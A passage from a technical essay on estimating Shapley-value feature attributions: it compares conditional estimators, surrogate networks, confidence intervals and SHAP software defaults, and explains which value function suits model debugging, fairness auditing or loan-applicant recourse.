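With σ = 0.1 and 2,000 records, the weights add up to about 200 for one kept feature, 10 for three and 0.03 for nine, where an exact match would count as 1. As these totals suggest, Aas and colleagues found that the method worked very well for small coalitions but did worse than the Gaussian and copula methods for larger ones. They recommend combining the methods, and in their ten-feature experiments they estimated from similar records for coalitions of up to three features and used a Gaussian or copula model for the rest.

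The method still splices two records, taking the kept features from the case and the missing ones from another record. With a small bandwidth, the two records nearly agree on the kept features, so the result is usually close to real data. Cohort Shapley avoids even this small mismatch by using the prediction for the other record with none of its values replaced.

Conditional inference trees, which Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas proposed for this purpose in 2020, define similarity in another way. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. For each coalition, the software grows a tree that predicts all the missing features jointly from the kept ones. It splits the records on a kept feature only if a statistical test finds that the missing features depend on it. To fill in a case, it finds the case's leaf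 and draws complete sets of missing values from the training records there.

These trees can handle categories as well as numbers, which the Gaussian, copula and distance methods can't do directly. Each set of missing values comes from one real record, so the missing features fit one another. How well they fit the kept features depends on how similar the records in the leaf are in those features. In a small sample, the test may detect no dependence, leaving the tree with a single leaf and producing off-manifold draws. The method also needs a separate tree for each coalition, which becomes impossible with many features.

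Adversarial random forests, which Watson and colleagues introduced in 2023, use one forest for all coalitions. The software first makes artificial records by drawing each feature separately, and trains a forest to distinguish them from real ones. It then makes new artificial records by drawing each feature separately within each leaf, and repeats this until the forest can no longer separate the two. At that point the features are roughly independent within a leaf. To fill in a case, the software picks a leaf compatible with the kept values and draws the missing values from that leaf.

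Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this method on penguin data in *xplainfi*. Given each penguin's island, bill length and other features, the method replaced body masses of 3,750, 4,200 and 4,650 grams with 4,298, 3,850 and 3,989 grams. They note that it handles mixed data without assuming a distribution, but takes more time and memory than a Gaussian model.

Knockoffs are artificial copies of all the features, made so that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. A copy can therefore replace a feature without disturbing its relation to the others. The package xplainfi uses knockoffs only for conditional importance, where they support a statistical test, and not for Shapley values. Their validity depends on a good model of the features, and the model may not have been good enough when Borgonovo and colleagues tried them on the Boston data.

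### One network for every coalition

Frye and colleagues' first method also fits a single model for all coalitions. They start with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder q(z | x) turns a record into a distribution over a few hidden coordinates z, and the decoder p(x | z) turns those coordinates back into a distribution over records. Frye and colleagues add a masked encoder, r(z | x_S), which receives only the kept features. To fill in a case, they draw z from the masked encoder and then a record from the decoder:

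$$\hat p(x'\mid x_S)=\int p(x'\mid z)\; r(z\mid x_S)\; dz.$$

They train the three networks together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

KL measures the difference between two distributions. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the masked encoder for departing from what the full encoder infers from the complete record. The third, weighted by β, keeps the hidden coordinates close to a simple distribution p(z), so that nearby values of z give similar records. The hidden coordinates correspond to the few causes that generate the data in Frye and colleagues' definition of the manifold. After tuning, they used two coordinates for the abalone measurements and sixteen for images of handwritten digits.

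The decoder draws each feature independently given z, so z must account for all the dependence between features. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree, but for some z the decoder gives each a 90% chance of being 1. The features will then disagree in 18% of the draws from that z, producing impossible records.

### Learning the coalition values directly

In the second method, Frye and colleagues train a surrogate network g to predict the output of the original model f from the kept features alone, without the replacement values. At each training step, they take a real record x, sample a coalition S of kept features with the probabilities in the Shapley formula, and overwrite the other features with −1, a value that never occurs in the data. They then adjust g to reduce the squared difference between g(x_S) and f(x).

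Squared loss leads the surrogate to the on-manifold value function. For a fixed coalition and fixed kept values, write the error as

$$f(X)-g(x_S)=\big[f(X)-v_{\text{on}}(S)\big]+\big[v_{\text{on}}(S)-g(x_S)\big].$$

The first bracket averages zero over realistic inputs with those kept values, because v_on(S) is the average of f(X) over the same inputs. The second bracket is a constant. When we square the sum and take the average, the cross term therefore disappears:

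$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(x_S))^2\mid X_S=x_S\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big)+\big(v_{\text{on}}(S)-g(x_S)\big)^2.$$

The variance doesn't depend on the surrogate, so the loss is smallest when g(x_S) = v_on(S). With enough data and a flexible enough network, training can approach this minimum for every coalition at once.

In the running example, where f = x₁ and the two features agree in 90% of records, 50 records match the coalition that keeps x₂ = 1. The model returns 1 for 45 of them and 0 for the other 5. A guess of g has an average squared error of 0.9(1 − g)² + 0.1g², which is smallest at g = 0.9, the on-manifold value. With absolute error, the best guess would be the median, so the surrogate would learn 1 instead of 0.9.

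The surrogate learns only from the original model's predictions for real records, so the original model's behaviour off the manifold does not affect the result. The surrogate can still be wrong about partial inputs that are rare in the data. It also produces no replacement values for an analyst to inspect.

The derivation also gives a way to compare estimators on real data, where nobody knows the true coalition values. The estimator with the lower average squared error in predicting f(x) from partial inputs is closer to the on-manifold values. Frye and colleagues report this error on test data:

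| Data set | Off-manifold | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

None of these errors can reach zero, because partial inputs don't determine the prediction. For the drug data, exact matching gives a lowest achievable error of 0.0436. The surrogate exceeds this by 0.0005, the autoencoder by 0.0100 and off-manifold values by 0.0198. The autoencoder therefore removed about half of the off-manifold method's excess error, but its estimates still typically differed from the on-manifold values by about 0.1 on the probability scale.

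The surrogate also gave more consistent results when Frye and colleagues repeated the training ten times. It needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations as the autoencoder for the same precision, because it returns a coalition's value in one step instead of averaging over many draws. However, each new predictive model needs a new surrogate, while one autoencoder serves every model trained on the same data. Someone who controls the surrogate can also alter the explanations, as Yeh and colleagues showed in their manipulation experiment.

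For the digits, on-manifold explanations highlighted the handwritten strokes, while off-manifold explanations were fainter and more scattered. Off-manifold scores came mostly from very large coalitions, because the classifier could recognize a digit only when few pixels had been replaced. The on-manifold explanations are easier to read, but nobody knows the correct pixel scores, so their clarity doesn't show that they are more accurate.

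Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) proposed a related remedy for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Explanation methods for text often delete words or replace them with a mask symbol. If a classifier was trained only on complete texts, its predictions on these altered texts may depend on accidents such as its random starting weights. Hase and colleagues therefore train the classifier itself on both complete texts and texts with missing words.

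If this training succeeds, the classifier's output for an incomplete text approaches p(y | x_S), the best forecast from the remaining words. A surrogate instead approaches the average output of a fixed model, and the two agree if that model returns the true probabilities. Because training on incomplete texts changes the model under study, it suits developers who still control the training but can't explain a classifier already in use.

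### How the estimators compare

Olsen and colleagues generalised the surrogate to any regression method. They set the missing features to zero and add a column for each feature that records whether it is missing, so that the method can distinguish a real zero from a missing value. Applying every coalition to every record turns 1,000 records with 8 features into 254,000 rows, and 1,000 records with 16 features into more than 65 million. Fitting a separate regression for each coalition avoids this large table but requires 2^d − 2 models for d features.

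To compare these methods with the others, they simulated eight normally distributed features with correlations between neighbours of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They trained predictive models on 1,000 records, ranging from linear regression to models with curved effects and interactions. They then measured how far each method's Shapley values for 250 test cases were from the true on-manifold values, which they could calculate to any precision.

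When the predictive model was a linear regression and the features were correlated, fitting a separate linear regression for each coalition worked best. Theory predicts this, because the expected value of a missing normally distributed feature is a linear function of the kept features, which makes every coalition value linear in them too. When the predictive model included products of features, the linear regressions did poorly, and the Gaussian and copula methods were clearly the most accurate if features were correlated. Among the separate regressions, projection pursuit regression, which adds up flexible curves of weighted sums of features, was the best for models with interactions. At a correlation of 0.9, it also beat the trees and the autoencoder on the curved models.

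The simulated features were normal, so the Gaussian and copula methods assumed the right distribution. Their lead reflects that correct assumption and may not carry over to real data. Off-manifold values were among the least accurate when features were correlated, but the study measured every method against on-manifold values, which off-manifold methods aren't designed to estimate. The same caveat applies to Aas and colleagues' finding that, for a linear model with three normal features, all their methods beat the off-manifold calculation at correlations above 0.05.

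Ignoring dependence between features was relatively more accurate with only 100 training records, and relatively less accurate with 5,000 or more. With little data, the error in estimating the dependence can offset part of the gain from accounting for it.

Olsen and colleagues also timed the methods on one of the models with curved effects and interactions:

| Method | Training | Explaining 250 cases |
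|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | 5 seconds | 36 minutes |
| Similar records (distance weights) | 4 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Conditional inference trees | 3 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Gaussian | under 1 second | 37 minutes |
| Gaussian copula | under 1 second | 41 minutes |
| Autoencoder | 1 minute | 38 minutes |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.7 minutes | under 1 second |
| Separate random forests | 59 minutes | 5 seconds |
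| Neural surrogate, Frye and colleagues' design | 14 hours | 2 seconds |
| Neural surrogate, Olsen and colleagues' design | 7.5 hours | 2 seconds |

The Gaussian method took about as long as the off-manifold one. With 250 cases, 254 coalitions and 250 draws for each, both methods query the model 15,875,000 times, which took about 35 minutes. The same number of queries to a linear model took about 3 seconds. When the predictive model is slow and has few features, drawing realistic replacement values adds little to the computing time. The greater drawback is having to assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, which is what makes the draws fast. Surrogates shift the computing to the training stage, and most of the training hours for the neural networks were spent trying different settings.

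Olsen and colleagues recommend the Gaussian, copula and similar methods if the analyst can specify the distribution almost correctly. Otherwise they recommend either a generative method, such as the trees or the autoencoder, or a regression similar in form to the predictive model. Regressions are slow to train but then produce each explanation almost instantly, so they suit an organisation that has to explain many predictions from one model. Drawing replacement values is usually quicker for only a few explanations.

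### Unrealistic inputs from a poor conditional model

Any method that draws replacement values from an estimated distribution depends on how good the estimate is. A poor estimate produces unrealistic draws, so the model again has to extrapolate, as with the sine and cosine. The analyst may not notice, because the method's name implies realistic inputs. In the RelShap experiments, for instance, even an on-manifold method produced some inputs in which life stage and age conflicted.

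Burk and colleagues found a milder case when they compared xplainfi with fippy, a Python package, on bike-rental data. Both packages redrew features from a Gaussian model, so they had to treat categories as numbers. The model can then draw 0.4 for a feature that is always 0 or 1, such as whether the date is a working day. The packages agreed closely on simulated data, but on the bike-rental data they gave different conditional importance scores to the year and to working days. Burk and colleagues suspect a small difference in how the packages implement the Gaussian model, combined with the model's poor fit to categories.

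Frye and colleagues' squared error can reveal only some of these problems. If the predictive model is linear, a coalition's value depends only on the averages of the missing features, so a method that gets those averages right will score well even if it draws half-days and negative counts. The analyst should therefore also look at the draws, or test whether a classifier can distinguish them from real records.

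### Current software and its statistical tests

The R package shapr began as the software for Aas and colleagues' paper. Its current version for R and Python, which Jullum, Olsen and colleagues described in 2025, offers a broad range of conditional estimators for Shapley values of single predictions. The package xplainfi computes importance over a whole data set. It offers both versions of SAGE, as well as permutation, conditional and drop-and-refit importance, with a choice of Gaussian models, conditional inference trees, adversarial random forests and, for conditional importance, knockoffs.

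For SAGE, xplainfi adds features one at a time in randomly chosen orders instead of evaluating every coalition. With 20 features and 100 orders, this requires at most 2,001 coalitions rather than more than a million.

In a tutorial, Burk and colleagues simulate an outcome equal to 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. The features x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and x₄ is irrelevant and independent. For a random forest, the scores were:

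| Feature | Coefficient | Permutation importance | Conditional importance (knockoffs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 6.67 | 3.06 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.152 | 0.0036 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1.82 | 1.87 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

Conditional importance removed nearly all of x₂'s inflated score, and the remaining score was not significant in a test based on the knockoffs (p = 0.11). If the features are standardised, x₁'s conditional importance under the true formula would be 2 × 4 × (1 − 0.8²) = 2.88, close to the estimate of 3.06.

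On the same data, the tutorial's drop-and-refit test gave both x₂ and x₄ p-values below one in ten million, although neither affects the outcome. The test compares the errors of two particular forests on the same records, and with many records it can detect a tiny difference that comes from how the forests grew. Hooker and colleagues found similar false alarms when they retrained forests.

Burk and colleagues left confidence intervals for SAGE out of the package. SAGE's creators had proposed some, but nobody had established their coverage, which is how often such intervals contain the true value. A 95% interval should contain it in 95% of repeated samples.

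### Confidence intervals for conditional Shapley importance

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, from September 2026, proposes intervals for a version of conditional SAGE. It scores a coalition by how well its value predicts the model's full output:

$$V(S)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-v_{\text{on}}(S))^2\big].$$

A feature's importance is its Shapley value in this game, and the importances add up to the variance of the predictions. The method fits a Gaussian copula on two thirds of the data and uses it to calculate scores for the remaining third. It repeats this with each third held out, so that every record gets a score. The estimate is the average score, and its standard error is calculated from the spread of the scores.

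Averaging a limited number of draws makes the squared error too large. In the running example, the prediction for (1,1) is 1 and the value of keeping x₂ is 0.9, so the true squared gap is 0.01. An average of 20 draws has a variance of 0.09/20 = 0.0045, which raises the expected squared gap to 0.0145. The paper removes this bias by splitting the draws into two halves, calculating the gap from each half and multiplying the two. The halves are independent, so the expected product is exactly 0.01.

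With five independent features and 500 records, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of 100 simulations. A related test gave false alarms 5% of the time and detected a coefficient of 0.25 in 99% of trials. But the intervals became unreliable when the first two features were correlated:

| Correlation | Coverage for x₁ | Coverage for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
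| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

More data made coverage worse. In a separate set of simulations at a correlation of 0.9, coverage for x₁ was 76% with 500 records, 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000. The reported standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, while the actual spread of the estimates stayed near 0.46. The paper attributes this to near-collinearity, which makes the conditional distribution hard to estimate precisely. It describes the estimator as consistent because its average error shrinks, but consistency also requires the spread to shrink, which these simulations don't show.

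Averaging over only 30 random orders of adding the features may explain much of the problem. At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ accounts for 8.41 of the variance if it is added before x₂ but only 0.76 if it is added after. In a sample of 30 orders, the share that puts x₁ first has a standard deviation of about 0.09, which gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.70. If all records in each third of the data share the same 30 orders, as the paper's formula suggests, averaging the thirds leaves an error of about 0.40, however many records there are. Combining this with the reported standard error of 0.15 gives a spread of 0.43 for 2,000 records, close to the observed 0.46.

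In that case, the remedy would be to use more feature orders. The paper varied the number of orders only with independent features, where the order makes no difference. It recommends reporting one joint score for features with correlations of about 0.9 or more, or estimating the standard error by resampling.

A wrong copula also reduced coverage. When x₁ and x₂ were most closely related at low values, a pattern that a Gaussian copula can't represent, coverage fell to 80% and 88%. The average errors were about 0.1, small compared with the width of the intervals in the other simulations, so the choice of copula may not be the only cause. The paper proves that the error from a wrong copula is at most proportional to the square root of its KL distance from the true one, but analysts of real data don't know that distance.

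Even with a reliable interval, a significant conditional score doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In another simulation, the model was 2x₁ + x₃, and the unused feature x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true conditional importance of x₂ was 1.28, and the method found it significant in all 60 trials, while the off-manifold version did so in 5% of them. For a model of concrete strength, all eight ingredients and conditions were significant, with age, cement and water ranked highest. This would be likely even if the model used only some of them, because the amounts of the ingredients in a mix depend on one another.

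## Which explanation serves which use: loans, biology and human analysts

An engineer who wants to know which ingredients predict the strength of concrete may not mind if an explanation gives credit to an ingredient the model doesn't use. The same explanation would mislead an engineer who is checking the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right value function depends on whether the reader is asking about the data or the model. They tried both kinds of Shapley value on a task of each type, using linear models.

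### Changing a loan applicant's features

For the loan task, Chen and colleagues used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default from features such as an applicant's age, number of open accounts and requested amount. They ranked each applicant's features in two ways, by off-manifold and by on-manifold Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one after another in the order of each ranking, and recorded the model's log odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). The better explanation makes the log odds fall faster.

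The log odds fell much faster with the off-manifold ranking, but in a logistic regression no other ranking can lower them faster. The log odds are a weighted sum of the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly that feature's off-manifold Shapley value. An applicant who changes the features with the largest off-manifold values first therefore gets the largest possible reduction at every step. The experiment could only measure how much less the on-manifold ranking lowers the log odds.

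The running example, with f = x₁ and 90% agreement between x₁ and x₂, shows where the shortfall comes from if we add 0.3x₃ to the model, where x₃ is an independent feature that is 1 half the time. A higher output means a higher risk. For an applicant with all three features equal to 1, the off-manifold values are 0.5, 0 and 0.15, and the on-manifold values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. Both rankings put x₁ first. An applicant who follows the on-manifold ranking would change x₂ next, which has no effect on the model, while one who follows the off-manifold ranking would change x₃ and lower the output by another 0.15.

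No real applicant took part in this experiment. People can't set their age to the average, and closing a bank account may change other features that the simulation held fixed. The experiment measured the model's estimate of risk, so it can't show whether the changes would make anyone more likely to repay. But it shows that applicants who want a better score from this model shouldn't spend effort changing features it ignores. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations should be "true to the model" in most applications of explainable AI.

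### Finding the genes behind a drug response

Chen and colleagues' second task comes from cancer research, where biologists use models to decide which genes to study further. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They then picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. The correlations among the genes were therefore real, but the researchers knew which genes affected the simulated response.

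They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once on-manifold and once off-manifold. A random ranking would place about four of the true genes in its first hundred. Both Shapley rankings did better than chance, and the on-manifold ranking found more true genes than the off-manifold one at each position in the list.

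If two genes are nearly identical in the data and only one affects the response, the Lasso may keep the wrong one and give the other a coefficient of zero. In that case, the off-manifold value of the gene that affects the response is also zero. On-manifold values divide the credit between the two genes, so a biologist who tests the top-ranked genes is more likely to include the right one.

A smaller simulation in the paper shows how correlated features share credit. The model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, all three features are standard normal, and the input is (1,1,1). If the features are independent, their importance values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9, the on-manifold formula gives them 2.45 and 2.55, which are nearly equal despite their different coefficients.

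Chen and colleagues found that changing the model can share credit between correlated genes with less computation. The Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, so for two identical genes, coefficients of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) fit equally well and incur the same penalty. The Elastic Net, which biologists use more often for this task, adds a penalty on the squared coefficients. That penalty is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so the Elastic Net splits the weight between the genes. Its off-manifold values recovered more true genes than the Lasso's, and did about as well as the Lasso's on-manifold values. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while estimating the on-manifold values took six hours.

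This experiment is more informative than the loan test because its result didn't follow from algebra alone. It was still a favourable case, because every true gene had the same effect, the effects added up, and the data set contained every gene that mattered. In a real study, a gene could rank highly on on-manifold values because it is associated with a cause that nobody measured. Only a laboratory experiment could show whether the gene itself affects the response.

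### Explanations in front of analysts

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, an audit by researchers at the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, showed explanations to people, which neither of the previous two experiments did. Its 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews. Five were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well.

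The cases came from five data sets on maternal health, German loans, home-equity credit, income and card fraud. For each case, participants saw a risk score from a logistic regression or a tree ensemble. Most cases also came with a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Some had no explanation, for comparison. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. They didn't know which of eight Shapley variants they were seeing.

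The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to cases that had no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| How the variant fills in absent features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform draws from a fixed range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
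| Off-manifold draws from one row | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Separate draws for every feature | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| On-manifold draws | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Records whose predictions fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No variant reliably changed accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out useful or harmful effects. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the 95% interval for their accuracy with separate draws would run from about 76% to 87%. The model's errors mattered much more, since participants were far more likely to be wrong when its score was wrong. They may have followed the score, or those cases may have been hard for both them and the model.

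Participants rated the explanations that used separate draws the clearest. The odds ratio was 1.52, so if participants called half of the average explanations clear, they would call about 60% of these clear. Of the variants that draw values from the data, this one goes furthest off the manifold. The audit suggests that explanations faithful to the model may be easier to follow than those that reflect complicated distributions.

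The results only weakly support that idea. Uniform draws ignore the data even more, and participants found them confusing. Off-manifold draws from one row are just as faithful to the model and scored 1.18. The two kinds of off-manifold explanation also tended to agree, so a large real difference in clarity between them is less likely. The gap between separate and on-manifold draws is only a little over one standard error, so the study doesn't establish that people find on-manifold explanations harder to read.

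A clear explanation need not be correct. Participants saw only four bars and a few sentences, not the artificial records behind them, so they could not notice an impossible input. An explanation that lists the features an analyst expects may look clear even if the model relied on something else. The audit also calculated standard technical measures, such as how quickly the model becomes uncertain when the top-ranked features are removed in order. None of these measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume they are easier to use.

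Confidence rose most with on-manifold draws, at 1.58, while accuracy stayed at 0.99. The audit warns that this combination risks automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. However, the rise in confidence doesn't measure how often an explanation persuaded someone to accept a wrong score.

The on-manifold explanations also approximated their intended Shapley values less accurately. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values so that all eight variants would run at the same speed. The network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 63% of the time for on-manifold draws, compared with 80% for draws from one row and 82% for separate draws. Because the on-manifold match rate was low, the results don't show how people would respond to accurate on-manifold values.

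### What the software calculates by default

Most users never choose a value function and instead use their software's default. For tree models, SHAP's default has been "auto" since version 0.47, released on 5 March 2025 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). If the user supplies a background data set, "auto" selects off-manifold values, which the package calls "interventional". Otherwise it selects path-dependent Tree SHAP. The release notes list no later change to this default up to version 0.52.0, released in May 2026.

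The change in 2025 mostly made existing behaviour explicit. Older documentation for SHAP named "interventional" as the default, but SHAP already switched to the path-dependent method when the user supplied no data. The claim in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that recent releases default to off-manifold values therefore holds only if the user supplies background data. Two analysts who run SHAP on the same model with the same settings can get different quantities if only one of them supplies data. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method for trees unless the user asks for the off-manifold one.

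A reader can tell which values a tree explanation contains by checking whether the code passes background data and reading the explainer's `feature_perturbation` attribute. For other models, the values depend on the masker, the part of SHAP that hides features. SHAP's *API Reference* describes an "Independent" masker, which averages over background data, an "Impute" masker, which estimates missing values from the observed ones, and a "Partition" masker, which hides closely related features together. The Partition masker produces fewer unrealistic inputs, but it still fills in the hidden group without regard to the features it keeps.

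For a linear model, an analyst can check by hand whether the scores are off-manifold. They are if each score equals the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. SHAP also has a correlation-dependent option for linear models, described in *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation*, which computes on-manifold values by assuming that the features are normally distributed.

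A nonzero score for a feature the model doesn't use is a sign that the values are on-manifold. A zero score is less informative, because path-dependent values are also zero for such a feature.

Labels in published work are less reliable than these checks. Ferrara lists Aas et al. and Frye et al. under the interventional approach, and Sundararajan and Najmi under the observational one, although each group favours the other approach. Readers can identify the approach more reliably from the formula or the sampling procedure.

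### Choosing by question

In a lending version of the running example, x₁ records whether an applicant lives in a certain district and x₂ records whether the applicant belongs to a protected group. The two features again agree for 90% of applicants. The model f = x₁ uses only the district, and an output of 1 means that the lender refuses the loan.

To debug a fixed model, a developer should use off-manifold Shapley values for a single prediction and permutation importance for accuracy over a data set. For an applicant at (1,1), the Shapley values of 0.5 for the district and 0 for the group correctly show that the model uses only the district. The main danger is extrapolation. Suppose that district and group always agreed, and that the model returned 5 at the impossible input (0,1). The off-manifold values would then be −0.75 for the district and 1.25 for the group, although the model would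 still return x₁ for every real applicant. Before acting on a surprising score, the developer should check whether the inputs behind it could ever reach the model.

**Finding predictive features.** An on-manifold measure over the whole data set, such as conditional SAGE, shows which features carry information about the predictions and, if the model is accurate, about the real outcome. In the example, it divides the predictions' variance of 0.25 into 0.17 for the district and 0.08 for the group. An analyst could mistake the 0.08 for evidence that group membership affects the outcome, but it only reflects the information membership gives about the district. Drop-and-refit importance is a more direct way to decide whether to keep collecting a feature, although two important features may both score low if they can replace each other.

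On-manifold Shapley values are the relevant ones for auditing whether a model uses a protected attribute indirectly, and the explanation includes the attribute even if the model never receives it. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with health surveys of 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Body mass index had an off-manifold value of zero but a nonzero on-manifold value.

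In the lending example, membership in the protected group also gets a score of 0.2. The score doesn't show whether the related feature is a legitimate reason for refusing a loan, and adding redundant columns shrinks it. An auditor should therefore also compare average predictions, which are 0.9 for members of the group and 0.1 for everyone else. This comparison needs no conditional model, and extra columns don't change it unless they change the predictions.

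Before advising an applicant to make a change, a lender should check that the applicant could really make it and run the model on the record that would result, including any effects on other features. Off-manifold Shapley values can suggest which changes to try, but they compare the applicant with the average record and don't predict the result of a particular action. Suppose that a different lender refuses anyone who has either of two problems, and that each problem independently affects half of all applicants. Someone who has both gets an off-manifold value of 0.125 for each, yet fixing only one changes nothing, because the other is still enough for a refusal. This failure couldn't appear in the loan experiment, which used a linear model, because the effect of changing one feature in such a model never depends on the others.
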